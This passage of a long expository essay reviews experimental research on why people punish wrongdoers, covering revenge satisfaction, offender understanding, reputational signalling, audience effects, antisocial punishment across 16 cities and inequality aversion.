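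Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009), in *What makes revenge satisfactory*, tested both ideas in a laboratory. They varied whether the offender suffered through the participant's revenge or by chance, and whether he indicated that he understood why. To measure satisfaction without relying on participants' own reports, they timed how quickly participants decided whether strings of letters were words. People recognise words faster when the words relate to something already on their minds, so someone who still wants revenge should recognise words about aggression quickly. By this measure, participants seemed most satisfied when they had taken revenge and the offender showed that he understood. According to In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance*, revenge without such understanding did not reduce aggressive thoughts.

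Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt reached the same conclusion from further experiments. Jarrett (2011) describes in *What makes revenge sweet?* how they tricked students into thinking that a fellow student had treated them unfairly. Students who took revenge were more satisfied when the culprit understood what it was for. But a culprit who replies without showing that he understands may seem to be insulting his victim again, so her dissatisfaction could be a reaction to the new insult. She might have been satisfied if he had said nothing.

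Gollwitzer also led *When harm done can never be balanced* (2014), a study of how people reacted to the killing of Osama bin Laden. Americans found his deliberate killing by soldiers more satisfying than an accidental death, such as in a plane crash, would have been. Those who had wanted revenge for the attacks of 2001 were more likely to feel that justice had been done, partly because they thought his death sent a message to other enemies. That message is at least partly a deterrent. His death also made people want further revenge, which would be surprising if it had satisfied them.

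In 1979 William Austin found that people wanted to punish an offender less if he had already suffered a misfortune. So his suffering appears to be part of what people want, though they would rather it came as a response to the wrong. As with the widow's watch, this condition doesn't make his suffering a means to something else.

### A milder penalty with a reason attached

If victims value the offender's understanding, they should be willing to give something up for it. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, tested whether people would accept a milder punishment if they could explain it. Pairs of strangers online had to adjust 50 sliders on a screen between them, for $1.50 each. One person divided the work and left the other with 40 or 45 of the sliders. (The researchers had allowed no fairer division, but the person who got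 most of the work didn't know this.)

Both then qualified for a surprise bonus of a dollar. The person with most of the work could leave the other's bonus alone, take 50 cents of it or take 90 cents, all at no cost. Someone who lost 90 cents simply received a 10-cent bonus and never learned that it could have been larger. Only the 50-cent deduction could come with a message, which differed between four groups. The choices of the 805 people in the final sample were as follows, in percentages:

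| Message sent with the 50-cent deduction | Took nothing | Took 50 cents | Took 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 20 | 43 |
| Your bonus has been reduced | 31 | 26 | 42 |
| It has been reduced because you were unfair | 34 | 41 | 25 |
| Your partner reduced it because you were unfair | 32 | 34 | 34 |

When the milder penalty came with a reason, 41 per cent of people chose it, compared with 20 per cent when it came with no message. The increase came mostly from people who would otherwise have taken 90 cents. Telling the offender about his loss without giving the reason made a smaller difference, which could be due to chance.

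Participants expected the offender to feel about equally bad whether or not he was told the reason for the deduction. On a scale from −100 to 100, they put his feelings at −43 if he learned only of the deduction and −45 if he also learned why. This suggests that people who want to give a reason don't do so because they expect being called unfair to add to the offender's suffering.

Deterrence explains some of the result. People who thought the milder penalty would make the offender treat others better were more likely to choose it. When Molnar and colleagues accounted for this belief, the effect of adding a reason fell from 15 percentage points to about 12. They infer that most of the effect has nothing to do with deterring him. That is probably right, but deterrence could explain more of the effect than this suggests, because participants rated his future behaviour after making their choice,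 and a single rating is a crude measure of what they had hoped to achieve.

The people who took 90 cents expected the offender to feel neither good nor bad about his 10 cents, since he wouldn't know what he had lost. A quarter of participants preferred a bigger loss that he would never notice, even when they could have told him that he had been unfair. This wouldn't satisfy a wish for him to feel pain or to understand. In an earlier study with imaginary money, one person who took the bonus in secret explained that the other player didn't deserve it, but that sending a message would be malicious. For people like this, what the offender deserves seems to concern what he has and not how he feels. They could also have wanted to make up for the unequal work by making the pay unequal too, and since punishment was free, they needn't have wanted it very much.

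### Understanding, remorse and reform

Molnar and colleagues point out that avengers in stories such as *Hamlet* and *Gladiator* take great risks to make sure the villain learns why he is about to die. Audiences who would feel cheated if he died without knowing apparently value his understanding for its own sake, since he has no time left to improve. Outside fiction, an offender who understands usually has time to change, and the punisher may want that change rather than the understanding itself.

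In 2014, Friederike Funk, Victoria McGeer and Mario Gollwitzer tried to separate the effect of an offender's understanding from the effect of his changing. They found that people were more satisfied after punishing when the offender acknowledged the punishment than when he gave no response. They were most satisfied when he also said that his attitude had changed for the better. That change matters to someone who wants to prevent further wrongs, but a pure retributivist has no obvious reason to care about it. Still, victims may be pleased by an offender's change of heart even if they didn't cause it. In *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas*, Funk and Mischkowski (2022) note that people were similarly satisfied that justice had been done whether or not they had punished. They therefore warn against treating whatever pleases people after a punishment as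 their motive for it.

In *A Painful Message* (2022), Aharoni, Simpson and colleagues measured people's wish to punish as well as their satisfaction. They gave 514 American adults summaries of a theft or an aggravated robbery and varied whether the offender had suffered from his sentence and whether he understood that he had done wrong. Participants were more satisfied with the sentence and wanted less punishment if the offender had suffered or understood his wrongdoing. The researchers were surprised that evidence of both had no more effect than evidence of one.

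This suggests that suffering and understanding can partly stand in for each other. *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?* goes further, concluding that people care mainly about understanding, because suffering made no difference once the offender understood. But the offender who "understood" in this experiment also felt regret and wanted to apologise. Such an offender is less likely to reoffend, and people may also think he deserves less punishment. The experiment therefore can't show that people wanted understanding alone.

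Mott and Solomon (2025), in *Undoing harm*, distinguish punishments that try to undo a harmful action from punishments that try to harm the person who did it. Making a vandal scrub the wall he painted would be an example of the first, and locking him in his room an example of the second. Across three studies, people expected offenders to improve more after a punishment aimed at undoing the harm. This expectation depended on which kind of punishment the offender believed he had received, even if he was mistaken and whatever the punisher had intended. If people mainly want to reform the vandal, they should therefore prefer to make him scrub the wall. Mott and Solomon did not ask which punishment people would rather impose, which would show whether they are willing to give up some reform to make an offender worse off.

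On this evidence, many people want an offender both to lose something and to know that he lost it because of what he did. They value this understanding partly for its own sake, and they will accept a smaller loss to get it. Some also value it as a means to reform, though not to deterrence. Understanding does not seem to be their only aim, since the experiments suggest that people would want to punish an offender less if he already understood, but not that they would want to let him off.

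### The punisher's own relief

People might also punish because they expect to enjoy it or to stop feeling angry. The best-known evidence is a brain-scanning experiment that Dominique de Quervain, Ernst Fehr and colleagues published in 2004. About fifteen men played a trust game and were scanned while they decided whether to punish a partner who had kept the money they entrusted to him. The striatum, a brain region that responds to rewards, was more active when the men could take money from the partner than when they could only punish him symbolically. Men with more activity there also spent more on punishment when they had to pay for it.

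The researchers took this as a sign that the men expected satisfaction from punishing. But the striatum also helps people to learn and to choose actions, so activity there doesn't prove that the men were anticipating pleasure. Nor does it show what the pleasure would have been about, since a man who wanted justice for its own sake might have had the same scan as one who wanted to punish for his own enjoyment. The comparison with symbolic punishment suggests that the men expected something from the partner's actual loss that disapproval alone would not have given them.

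Punishing often feels bad. Gollwitzer told the Association for Psychological Science in 2011 that revenge generally has "a low chance of being successful or satisfying". In 2008 Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert reported three studies in which students played a game for money and met a free rider. Students who could punish the free rider felt worse afterwards than those who couldn't, although people had predicted that punishing would make them feel better. The punishers seem to have kept thinking about the free rider, while the others stopped.

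The students may have been wrong because they imagined a free rider who understood why he was being punished. In the study by Funk and colleagues, people predicted their satisfaction accurately once they knew whether the offender would respond. Punishers may also play down any enjoyment they feel. In *Feeling bad about feeling good?*, Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer found in four experiments with 2,039 people that others judge victims who take revenge as more immoral, especially if they enjoy it.

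*Sweet Revenge Feels Less Bitter* (2021) measured feelings indirectly, by asking participants to rate unfamiliar symbols. People tend to rate such a symbol as more pleasant when they have just seen something they like. Participants who wanted revenge reacted more positively after blasting noise at someone who had provoked them than at someone who hadn't. But in a second experiment, people reacted even more positively when they punished nobody. Revenge may give a brief pleasure that only partly makes up for the unpleasantness of hurting someone.

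None of this rules out relief as the motive, because people can punish in order to feel better and then be disappointed. But In-Mind reports that when Gollwitzer and Brad Bushman tested this motive, people punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected it to improve their mood.

Funk and Mischkowski's own experiment is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. They ran a public-goods game in Germany with 203 people who had understood the rules. Each player received 4 euros and could later spend money to take four times as much from another player. Some knew they would find out how much the other players regretted their contributions and how much those players would give next time, while the rest knew they would not. Knowing they would find out made no difference to how much they punished.

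The researchers had expected players who cared about the effects of punishment to punish more if they could learn about those effects. But punishment can change a free rider whether or not the punisher hears about it. The result suggests, as in the similar experiments on helping, that these players weren't punishing for the pleasure of hearing that a free rider was sorry, though they may still have wanted him to be. This evidence is less convincing because about 70 per cent of the players punished nobody, and those who did punish couldn't be sure that the news would be good.

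Relief is therefore unlikely to be people's main goal in punishing, although it may encourage some of them. Their satisfaction is easier to explain as a response to achieving their goal than as the goal itself.

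## Reputation and signalling as explanations

In a one-shot anonymous game, a player who pays to punish a stranger never gets the money back. Outside the laboratory, people who see her confront a cheat may decide that she is honest, and that reputation can be worth more to her than the trouble she took.

Reputation could explain punishment in two ways. People may punish in order to look good, in which case they would be just as happy to be admired without punishing anyone. Or reputation may explain why people sincerely want to punish. Those who were outraged by wrongdoing may have earned other people's trust and done better as a result, so that outrage spread through evolution or learning. As with deterrence, the benefit that made outrage spread needn't be what punishers want, so only the first explanation implies that people punish as a means to something else.

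### How punishing a stranger could pay

Live Science's *The Evolution of Moral Outrage* gives the example of Dan, who criticises his colleague Ted for going on Facebook at work. Their boss may reward Dan for this, and another colleague, Charlotte, may conclude that Dan wouldn't slack off on an important project.

But a lazy man can criticise Ted too, so why should Charlotte believe it? Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, answer with a theory that biologists use to explain the peacock's tail. A costly display is informative if it costs less for those who have the quality it advertises. Punishing takes effort and risks retaliation, but there are two reasons why trustworthy people may find it cheaper on balance:

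- They gain more from preventing wrongs. Some people find that honesty pays, because those they treat well return the favour or because an employer rewards them. The same people can expect similar rewards for protecting others.
- They have more partners, who can shield them from retaliation or join in the punishment.

The first reason assumes that punishment prevents some wrongdoing. On that version, signalling and deterrence work together to make punishment pay.

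In the model, a Signaller decides whether to punish a selfish person, and a Chooser then decides whether to take the Signaller as a partner. The Chooser can't see directly whether the Signaller is trustworthy. Suppose that half of 200 Signallers are trustworthy, and that a Chooser gains 1 from each trustworthy partner but loses 2 to each exploitative one. Accepting all 200 would lose 100 (100 × 1 − 100 × 2).

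Now suppose that 40 per cent of the trustworthy Signallers and 10 per cent of the exploitative ones would lose less by punishing than they would gain by being chosen. If they all punish, there are 40 trustworthy punishers and 10 exploitative ones. Choosers who accept all 50 gain 20 (40 × 1 − 10 × 2). If they accepted the other 150, they would lose 120 (60 × 1 − 90 × 2). They should therefore accept only punishers, which makes punishing worthwhile for these Signallers. Neither side can do better by behaving differently, so the arrangement is stable.

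Helping can make punishment useless as a signal. Suppose Signallers can also help a stranger, and that helping is easy for 80 per cent of the trustworthy ones and 10 per cent of the exploitative ones, regardless of how easy they find punishing. Those who punish but do not help then include 8 trustworthy people and 9 exploitative ones, so Choosers would lose 10 by accepting them. Those who help but do not punish include 48 trustworthy people and 9 exploitative ones, so Choosers would gain 30 by accepting them. Choosers should therefore consider only whether someone helps, which leaves nobody with a reputational reason to punish.

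The model therefore predicts that people will punish the same wrong less often when they can also help someone. Desert gives them no reason to punish less, because the punishment a selfish person deserves doesn't depend on whether the punisher could also help someone.

### Whether punishers earn trust

Jordan and colleagues tested this online with about 400 pairs of people in each of three groups. In the first stage, Signallers could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money, share money themselves, or do both. In the second stage, a Chooser decided how much money to entrust to the Signaller. The experimenters tripled it, and the Signaller returned as much as she liked. Signallers knew from the start that the Chooser could take their earlier behaviour into account. The results were as follows, with differences in percentage points:

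| | Could only punish | Could punish and help | Could only help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers who punished | 41% | 30% | – |
| Signallers who helped | – | 82% | 81% |
| Extra money entrusted to punishers | 16 | 4 | – |
| Extra money entrusted to helpers | – | 37 | 39 |
| Extra money returned by punishers | 8 | −0.3 | – |
| Extra money returned by helpers | – | 22 | 25 |

Choosers trusted punishers more when Signallers could only punish, and those punishers were in fact more trustworthy. When Signallers could also help, punishing earned them little trust, and punishers were no more trustworthy than others once the researchers accounted for who had helped. Having the option to punish did not change how many Signallers helped or how much Choosers trusted those who did.

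Choosers seem to have sent punishers more money mainly because they took punishment as a sign of honesty, not toughness. In a further experiment, some Choosers played an ultimatum game instead, where they would have reason to offer more to someone they expected to retaliate against a low offer. They offered punishers only 3 percentage points more than non-punishers, compared with 16 in the trust game.

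The trust that punishers earned shows that people can benefit from punishing, which supports a reputational origin for the wish to punish, but it does not show that they punished in order to benefit. The fall in punishment from 41 to 30 per cent is better evidence that some people punish to look good, because the wrong was the same in both groups. But punishment might also have fallen because people who had just refused to share felt hypocritical about punishing someone else for it, or because people who had shared felt that they had done enough. Even when punishing earned little trust, people punished nearly three quarters as often. Jordan and colleagues also say that punishers need not be consciously signalling and may be acting on moral outrage.

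If people punish to attract partners, they should punish more when they have to compete for them. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani tested this in a 2022 study, *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners in an experimental game*. People spent more on punishing when others could see it, but competing to be chosen had no clear effect beyond that of being watched. Choosers preferred whoever had spent more, though the preference was stronger for helping than for punishing. The lack of a clear effect from competition is not what we would expect if people were punishing as a calculated bid for partners.

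### Punishing in front of an audience

*Audience effects on moralistic punishment* (Kurzban, DeScioli and O'Brien, 2007) varied only who would know about the punishment. In the second experiment, 87 students read about a player in a prisoner's dilemma who had defected after his partner cooperated, earning $30 and leaving the partner with nothing. Each student received $10 and could spend any of it to reduce the defector's payment by three dollars for each dollar spent.

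In the anonymous condition, students put the money they spent on punishment in a sealed envelope and dropped it through a slit in a bin as they left, so even the experimenters couldn't tell who had spent what. In another condition, each student counted out the money in front of an experimenter. In a third, they expected to stand up and announce the amount to everyone in the session.

| Who would know | Students who punished | Average spent |
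|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 42% | $1.06 |
| The experimenter | 65% | $2.54 |
| Everyone in the session | 67% | $3.17 |

The defector deserved the same punishment whoever was watching, so desert alone doesn't explain why students spent three times as much in front of an audience. If the anonymous students spent what people spend when reputation plays no part, about two thirds of the spending in front of everyone was due to the audience. The effect was weaker in an earlier experiment with a different game. The share who punished rose only from 38 per cent when nobody would know to 47 per cent when the experimenter would, although significantly more people spent over half their money when the experimenter would know.

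No student wrote afterwards that they had punished because others would know, but they may not have realised it or may not have wanted to say so. Independent raters found the comments slightly angrier when students had expected others to know. An audience may therefore make people feel angrier rather than only act angrier, which would suggest that the outrage is sincere but stronger when reputation is at stake.

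One incident fits particularly well with the claim that people punish to look good. At least one student who had to announce a decision to the room lied about it. The researchers hadn't expected this and did not record it, but they suspect that those who lied had punished little. If someone wanted only a reputation for punishing, we would expect her to keep her money and claim to have punished. The lie alone would not help someone who wanted the defector to lose money, because she would have to spend some of her own to make that happen.

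Piazza and Bering (2008), in *The effects of perceived anonymity on altruistic punishment*, point out that earlier studies, including the experiments by Kurzban and colleagues, confounded whether other people learn what someone decided with whether they learn who decided it. A decision can harm someone's reputation only if others know who made it. If people punish more when someone will see their decision without knowing whose it is, they may be responding to a sense of being watched without expecting to gain anything.

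Being watched also seems to affect punishment by victims less than punishment by bystanders. Kurzban and colleagues contrast their results with a 1995 study by Bolton and Zwick, in which hiding people's decisions from the experimenter made little difference to whether they punished someone who had treated them unfairly. In *Onymity promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, players who knew who the others were cooperated more but did not punish more. If anything, they punished less, though the difference could have been due to chance. The wish to look good therefore explains why bystanders punish better than it explains why victims do.

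### Reputation when nobody is watching

Many people punish even when nobody can identify them, as 42 per cent of the students in the anonymous condition did. *Signaling when no one is watching* (Jordan and Rand, 2019) argues that reputation can help explain this too. Other people can usually see what we do, and checking whether they can takes effort, so it may be better to act by default as if somebody is watching.

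They imagine someone who misses an office collection for a homelessness charity because she is in a meeting. After work, with no colleagues around, she sees a stranger insult a homeless person in the street. Because she has missed a chance to show her generosity, confronting the stranger would be an unusually useful signal if anyone were watching. If she relies on habits formed in front of other people, she should be angrier than if she had been able to donate.

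Jordan and Rand tested this by removing the Chooser from the 2016 experiment, so that nobody could reward a punisher. People still reacted less strongly to selfishness when they could also share money. Across seven experiments with 8,440 people, average outrage on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 when they could share and 35 when they couldn't. In four experiments with 6,076 people, 27 per cent paid to punish when they could share and 32 per cent when they couldn't. Being able to condemn or punish did not make people share less, so simply having two things to do doesn't explain the result.

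The researchers checked several other explanations. Some participants may have wrongly believed that other players could affect their payment, but excluding those who said so made little difference. People who refused to share may also have felt hypocritical or sympathised with the selfish player. To test this, the researchers invited participants back about two weeks later and gave all of them a chance to share. Those who shared this time would presumably have shared before, and they too had been less outraged in the original experiment if they had been given the chance to share in it. The effect was larger among those who didn't share, so hypocrisy or sympathy may explain part of it, but not all.

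These results are better evidence that reputation influences sincere outrage than that people deliberately try to look good, because most participants understood that there was nobody to impress. But people may have used the outrage scale to condemn the selfish player without feeling any angrier. Removing the chance to share raised the rate of punishment by only five percentage points, and more than a quarter of people punished even when sharing gave them a better way to show their generosity. Reputation could still have influenced those people, since punishment can sometimes be a useful signal even when sharing is possible, but the experiments do not show that it did.

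If people punish anonymously out of habit, those who think more carefully should be less affected by reputational cues that no longer matter. Jordan and Rand measured how carefully participants thought, using questions about the rules of the game and a test in which the obvious answers are wrong. In anonymous games, the option of sharing had less effect on punishment among the more deliberate participants. When reputation was really at stake, it affected them as much as the others. This suggests that some anonymous punishment comes from a habit that people can partly set aside when they think about the situation. But the option of sharing affected deliberate people's outrage as much as anyone else's, so they seem to have still felt the anger when they stopped paying for a useless signal.

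People may also punish to look good to themselves. In one experiment, participants rated from 1 (not at all) to 7 how much they had cared about what their decisions would say about them. The average was 3.4 for seeming good in their own eyes, 2.9 for seeming good to others and 2.7 for seeming good to the experimenters. So the wish to think well of oneself may matter more than the wish to impress others, and hiding the punishment does not remove it.

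If punishment arose because it improves the punisher's reputation, sincere punishers may even fare better than calculating ones. Jordan and Rand note that people may think badly of someone who appears to calculate before doing the right thing. If Charlotte suspects that Dan criticised Ted only to impress her, she has less reason to trust him when she isn't looking. Dan's best way to convince her may be to care about slacking whether or not anyone is watching. The benefits of a good reputation would then help explain why he cares, even though he wouldn't be criticising Ted to get them.

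### Punishing to avoid being next

Bystanders may also punish to protect themselves. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit*, argue that our ancestors lived in small groups, where someone who cheated another person might cheat you next. On their account, people evolved to treat the mistreatment of others as a warning, and to punish it to deter mistreatment of themselves, their relatives and their friends. They don't claim that players in an anonymous game expect to meet the dictator again, because the disposition may operate even where it no longer brings any benefit.

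In the first of two experiments, dictators who gave less to the recipient also placed less value on the punisher's welfare in a separate task (r = 0.43). Punishers expected this and punished accordingly. However, their estimates of how much a dictator valued them and how much he valued the recipient were so similar that it was hard to determine from the experiment which one made them punish.

The second experiment separated the two. Each dictator divided a dollar with each of several people online, giving them either 50 cents or 10. About a hundred punishers learned how the dictator had treated both them and another player. They punished him more if he had given them only 10 cents. Being mean to the other player had no significant effect on punishment, and the estimated effect was about a seventh as large. Another group of punishers knew only how he had treated two other people, and this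 did affect how much they punished him.

This pattern is hard to explain if people punish to advertise their fairness, because punishing someone for being mean to a stranger, even though he was generous to you, would be an excellent sign of a disinterested concern for fairness. Krasnow and colleagues accept that punishment sometimes works as a signal but argue that signalling can't explain this pattern. It is also hard to explain if people punish because wrongdoers deserve it, since a stranger who receives 10 cents has suffered the same wrong however the dictator treated the punisher.

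Still, the experiment doesn't show that bystanders care only about their own safety. It had about a hundred participants, who could each spend at most 50 cents, so it could easily have missed a modest concern for the other player. Someone who has just received a fair share may also think it ungrateful to fine the person who gave it to her, even if she thinks he deserves it. Like the signalling model, this theory is mainly about how the disposition to punish arose, which doesn't settle what punishers want.

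## Punishment of people who cooperate

In most public-goods games, a few players pay to punish someone who has done nothing wrong. They should have no wish to do this if people punish because wrongdoers deserve it. Researchers gave these cases little attention until they ran the game outside Western Europe and the United States.

### The game in 16 cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 university students play the public-goods game in 16 cities, from Boston and Zurich to Chengdu and Muscat. The stakes and the cost of punishing were the same as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, but each group of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Players never learned who had punished them. The researchers define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did.

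Students in all the cities punished free riders, and the cities differed only slightly in how harshly. They differed enormously in antisocial punishment. Students in Boston hardly ever punished anyone who had matched or exceeded their own contribution, while in some cities students punished such people as harshly as they punished free riders. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows in the three cities with the least antisocial punishment and the three with the most:

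| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Across the 16 cities, people who could punish each other contributed less where there was more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). Free riders in those cities also responded less to punishment, perhaps because they saw little point in contributing more if someone might punish them for that too.

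Antisocial punishment may not be the only reason students in some cities contributed less. In the cities where it later became common, students already contributed less in the first round, before any punishment. Something else about those cities, such as how far students trust strangers, could explain both the low contributions and the antisocial punishment. But Herrmann and colleagues also found that, within the same city, groups with more antisocial punishment contributed less in later rounds, even after adjusting for their first-round contributions.

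The researchers found that antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging less strongly in surveys, and in countries that scored lower on the rule of law, an index that covers trust in the police and the courts. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, the economist Herbert Gintis also linked it to a lack of democracy, although China, which scores poorly on democracy, had relatively little antisocial punishment. These correlations suggest that local culture matters, but with one group of students representing each country, they can't show which part of it does.

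### Paying someone back

Herrmann and colleagues think revenge explains much of the antisocial punishment. Cooperators do most of the punishing of free riders, so a free rider who has just lost tokens can guess that cooperators were responsible. Over the whole sample, players who were punished more in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. The link was clear in seven cities, weaker in two and not statistically significant in the other seven.

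*Punishment as a Means of Competition* objects that people cannot take precise revenge when they don't know who punished them. That is true, but angry people may punish someone they only suspect. A better objection is that a free rider who stays in the same group for ten rounds has a practical reason to retaliate, since he may hope to frighten the cooperators into leaving him alone. This would be deterrence, though it would benefit him and harm the group.

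Some players in Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Revenge is a less natural explanation here because players never met again. The punishers might have been taking out their anger at an earlier group on a new one, or retaliating in advance against someone they expected to punish them.

### Getting ahead

Punishment costs the target three times what it costs the punisher, so a player can also use it to get ahead of the target. Suppose two players each have 24 tokens, and one spends 4 to punish the other. The punisher ends with 20 and the target with 12, so the punisher has fewer tokens than before but 8 more than the target. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) argue in *Homo homini lupus?* that people punish cooperators to compete for status, and that in some societies a higher rank may be worth what they spend on punishment.

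If they are right, people should stop punishing cooperators when each token spent takes only one from the target, because the gap between punisher and target no longer changes. The evidence on this conflicts. Sylwester and colleagues report that antisocial punishment disappeared at that price in a Swiss experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, but that American free riders in a study by Carpenter punished cooperators regardless of the price. Egas and Riedl, who ran the game with Dutch speakers around the world, found that antisocial punishment became less common but did not disappear. It made up 28 per cent of all punishment when the target lost three times as much as the punisher, about 20 per cent when both lost the same, and still 13 per cent when the punisher lost three times as much as the target.

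People do less of every kind of punishment as the price rises, so the falling share means that antisocial punishment fell faster than the rest. We would expect this if some of these punishers wanted to get ahead. That motive doesn't explain the 13 per cent, since those players fell further behind the people they punished. They may have acted from spite, a wish for someone else to have less even when there is nothing to gain from it. Crockett and colleagues suggest a similar motive for the few men in Zurich who punished generous trustees, because these men punished equally whether or not the trustee would find out. But behaviour this rare could also be the result of mistakes.

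A dislike of inequality can also lead someone to punish a cooperator. Thöni (2013), in *Inequality aversion and antisocial punishment*, gives an example with three players. Two contribute everything and earn 20 tokens each, while a free rider earns 40. One contributor spends 10 tokens to take 30 from the free rider, which leaves the two of them with 10 each. She is now behind the other contributor, who punished nobody and still has 20. If she dislikes being behind strongly enough, she will take tokens from him as well, and in this example she would rather everyone ended with nothing.

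Someone who punishes to make earnings more equal would never punish when she was already the richest in her group. But in Fehr and Gächter's data, Thöni found that the top earners, who contributed least, took an average of 1.6 tokens from people no richer than themselves, compared with 0.43 tokens for other players. Thöni concludes that most antisocial punishment is not motivated by a wish for equality. The top earners' behaviour looks more like competition or spite.

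### Showing people up and standing out

A colleague who volunteers for every unpleasant job can make everybody else look lazy, and they may resent the colleague for it. The psychologist Benoît Monin calls this hostility "do-gooder derogation", and Herrmann and colleagues suggest that it may lead low contributors in economic games to punish high ones. Outside such games, according to *No good deed goes unpunished*, people often dislike those who offer them help and may accuse those who do good in public of "virtue signalling".

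People might also punish generosity because it is unusual. *A normative explanation of antisocial punishment* (Irwin and Horne, 2013) reports an experiment on descriptive norms, or what most people in a group do. These norms encouraged people to punish unusually generous members but not unusually stingy ones. Henrich and colleagues recorded refusals of very generous offers in six populations, and these may have a similar cause.

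Craig Parks and Asako Stone found both motives in a 2010 study. Their participants often wanted to expel a member who gave a lot to the group and took little from it. Some felt that this person set a standard they didn't want to meet, while others saw him as breaking the rules.

In most of the 16 cities, however, people punished the most generous players less than those who had contributed the same as the punisher or slightly more. Neither resentment at being shown up nor dislike of anyone who stands out can explain most of this pattern, because either motive should have led people to punish the most generous players hardest. Herrmann and colleagues point out that some punishers may have wanted their targets to contribute more. A player who gave 8 tokens might punish another who also gave 8, because he would gain if she gave 20. She would not know who had punished her and might assume it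 was someone more generous. Sylwester and colleagues note that in 12 of the 16 cities, people who received antisocial punishment did not then contribute less. So some antisocial punishment may be an attempt, though a hypocritical one, to get more cooperation.

### Separating revenge from a wish for equality

Someone who punishes a free rider may want to hurt him or to catch up with him. Bone and Raihani (2015), in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge and a desire for equality*, separated the two in a game for 2,456 pairs of Americans online. One player could steal 20 cents from the other, who started with $1.10. The potential thief's starting money varied, so the same theft could leave the victim ahead of the thief, level with him or behind. Victims could then spend up to 20 cents on punishment. For some, each cent took three from the thief, and for others it took only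 one, which could hurt him but never narrow the gap. The percentages who punished were:

| What the other player did | Each cent took three | Each cent took one |
|---|---|---|
| Did not steal | 4 | 3 |
| Stole, but the victim was still ahead or level | 19 | 6 |
| Stole, and the victim fell behind | 34 | 10 |

Victims punished thieves even when they had not fallen behind, and some did so even when punishment couldn't narrow the gap. A wish for equality doesn't explain either result. Bone and Raihani call this motive revenge, using the word only to describe the behaviour. But victims who had fallen behind were more likely to punish when each cent they spent took three from the thief, and the most common choice among those who punished was the exact amount that left both players with the same money.

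Desert does not easily explain that exact amount. The thief stole 20 cents in every version, so he deserved the same punishment in each, yet victims took more from him the further they had fallen behind him. When the theft left them ahead or level, those who punished with the more powerful fines most often chose the maximum, which took 60 cents for a theft of 20, so they also do not seem to have been trying to fit the punishment to the wrong.

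Results from other experiments differ on how much each motive matters. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, found in a similar game that victims punished only when the theft left them worse off than the thief. Bone and Raihani suspect that losing 20 cents from $1.10 feels worse than losing it from 70 cents, the amount in the earlier game, because it leaves the victim with less than a dollar. The earlier sample also included people in India. *The urge to punish is not only about revenge*, published in The Conversation, describes a later experiment in which people punished players who had benefited from an unfair outcome without stealing anything.

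The 3 or 4 per cent who punished someone for *not* stealing had lost nothing and had not fallen behind, so neither revenge nor a wish for equality explains what they did. Competition doesn't explain it well either, since they were just as likely to punish when punishing could not put them further ahead. *Punishment* cites this study among others as evidence that antisocial punishment is very rare when it can't change who is ahead, but here it was equally rare when it could. Bone and Raihani think these players may have made a mistake or misunderstood the game.

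### Willingness to pay and the wish for desert

The fact that a player gives up money to hurt a stranger, even when this brings the group no benefit, is not enough to show that the player values retribution, which means wanting wrongdoers to get what they deserve. Students in Muscat and Athens paid to hurt people who had been at least as generous as they were, at the same price as hurting people who had given less. Their groups contributed no more with punishment than without it, and the players also lost whatever they spent on punishing and whatever others took from them.

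Whom people pay to punish, and for what, can show their motive. In the Swiss experiment by Falk and colleagues, players who had cooperated mostly punished those who hadn't, even at a price where punishing could no longer change the gap between them. Players who had not cooperated punished both kinds of people about equally and stopped at that price. The cooperators' behaviour fits desert, or at least revenge, while the others seem to have been competing, a difference that an average for the whole group would have hidden.

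For the same reason, antisocial punishment does little to weaken the evidence from the hidden-punishment experiment by Crockett and colleagues. A general taste for hurting people could not have made players punish unfair returns more than fair ones, or returns chosen by a person more than those chosen by a computer. Antisocial punishment is a bigger problem for studies that treat any payment to punish as evidence of a desire for justice.

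Punishing cooperators could still be retribution if the punisher believes they deserve it. He may think that a do-gooder is showing off, or that whoever took his tokens last round had no right to. This is plausible for the people in Parks and Stone's study who saw the generous member as a rule breaker, and for some of those taking revenge. It is much less plausible for people who stop punishing when the price changes and punishment no longer puts them ahead, because the cooperator would deserve it just as much as before.

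The reply also needs evidence other than the punishment itself. If we infer from every act of punishment that the punisher thought it deserved, no experiment could count against retribution. An experimenter could ask players, before they know what punishment will cost or whom they will meet, how much someone who contributes 15 tokens deserves to lose when the others contribute 5. If players answer "nothing" but later punish such a person, they are not punishing because they think the person deserves it.

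## Punishment by infants and young children

Adults in Muscat and Boston pay to punish different people, so they have presumably learned from those around them, at least in part, whom to punish. Young children have had less time to learn. If they already want wrongdoers to suffer, even when the suffering can't prevent future wrongs, that desire probably doesn't come from years of seeing that punishment works.

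### What an early start would show

Retribution may be a rule of thumb that each person learns from experience. A child who wants other children to stop hitting and snatching might notice that they stop when adults punish them, and eventually want every offender punished without thinking about why. If so, children should want to prevent wrongs before they want wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it. If children instead wanted wrongdoers to suffer before they understood that punishment changes behaviour, they couldn't have come to want this by reasoning about prevention.

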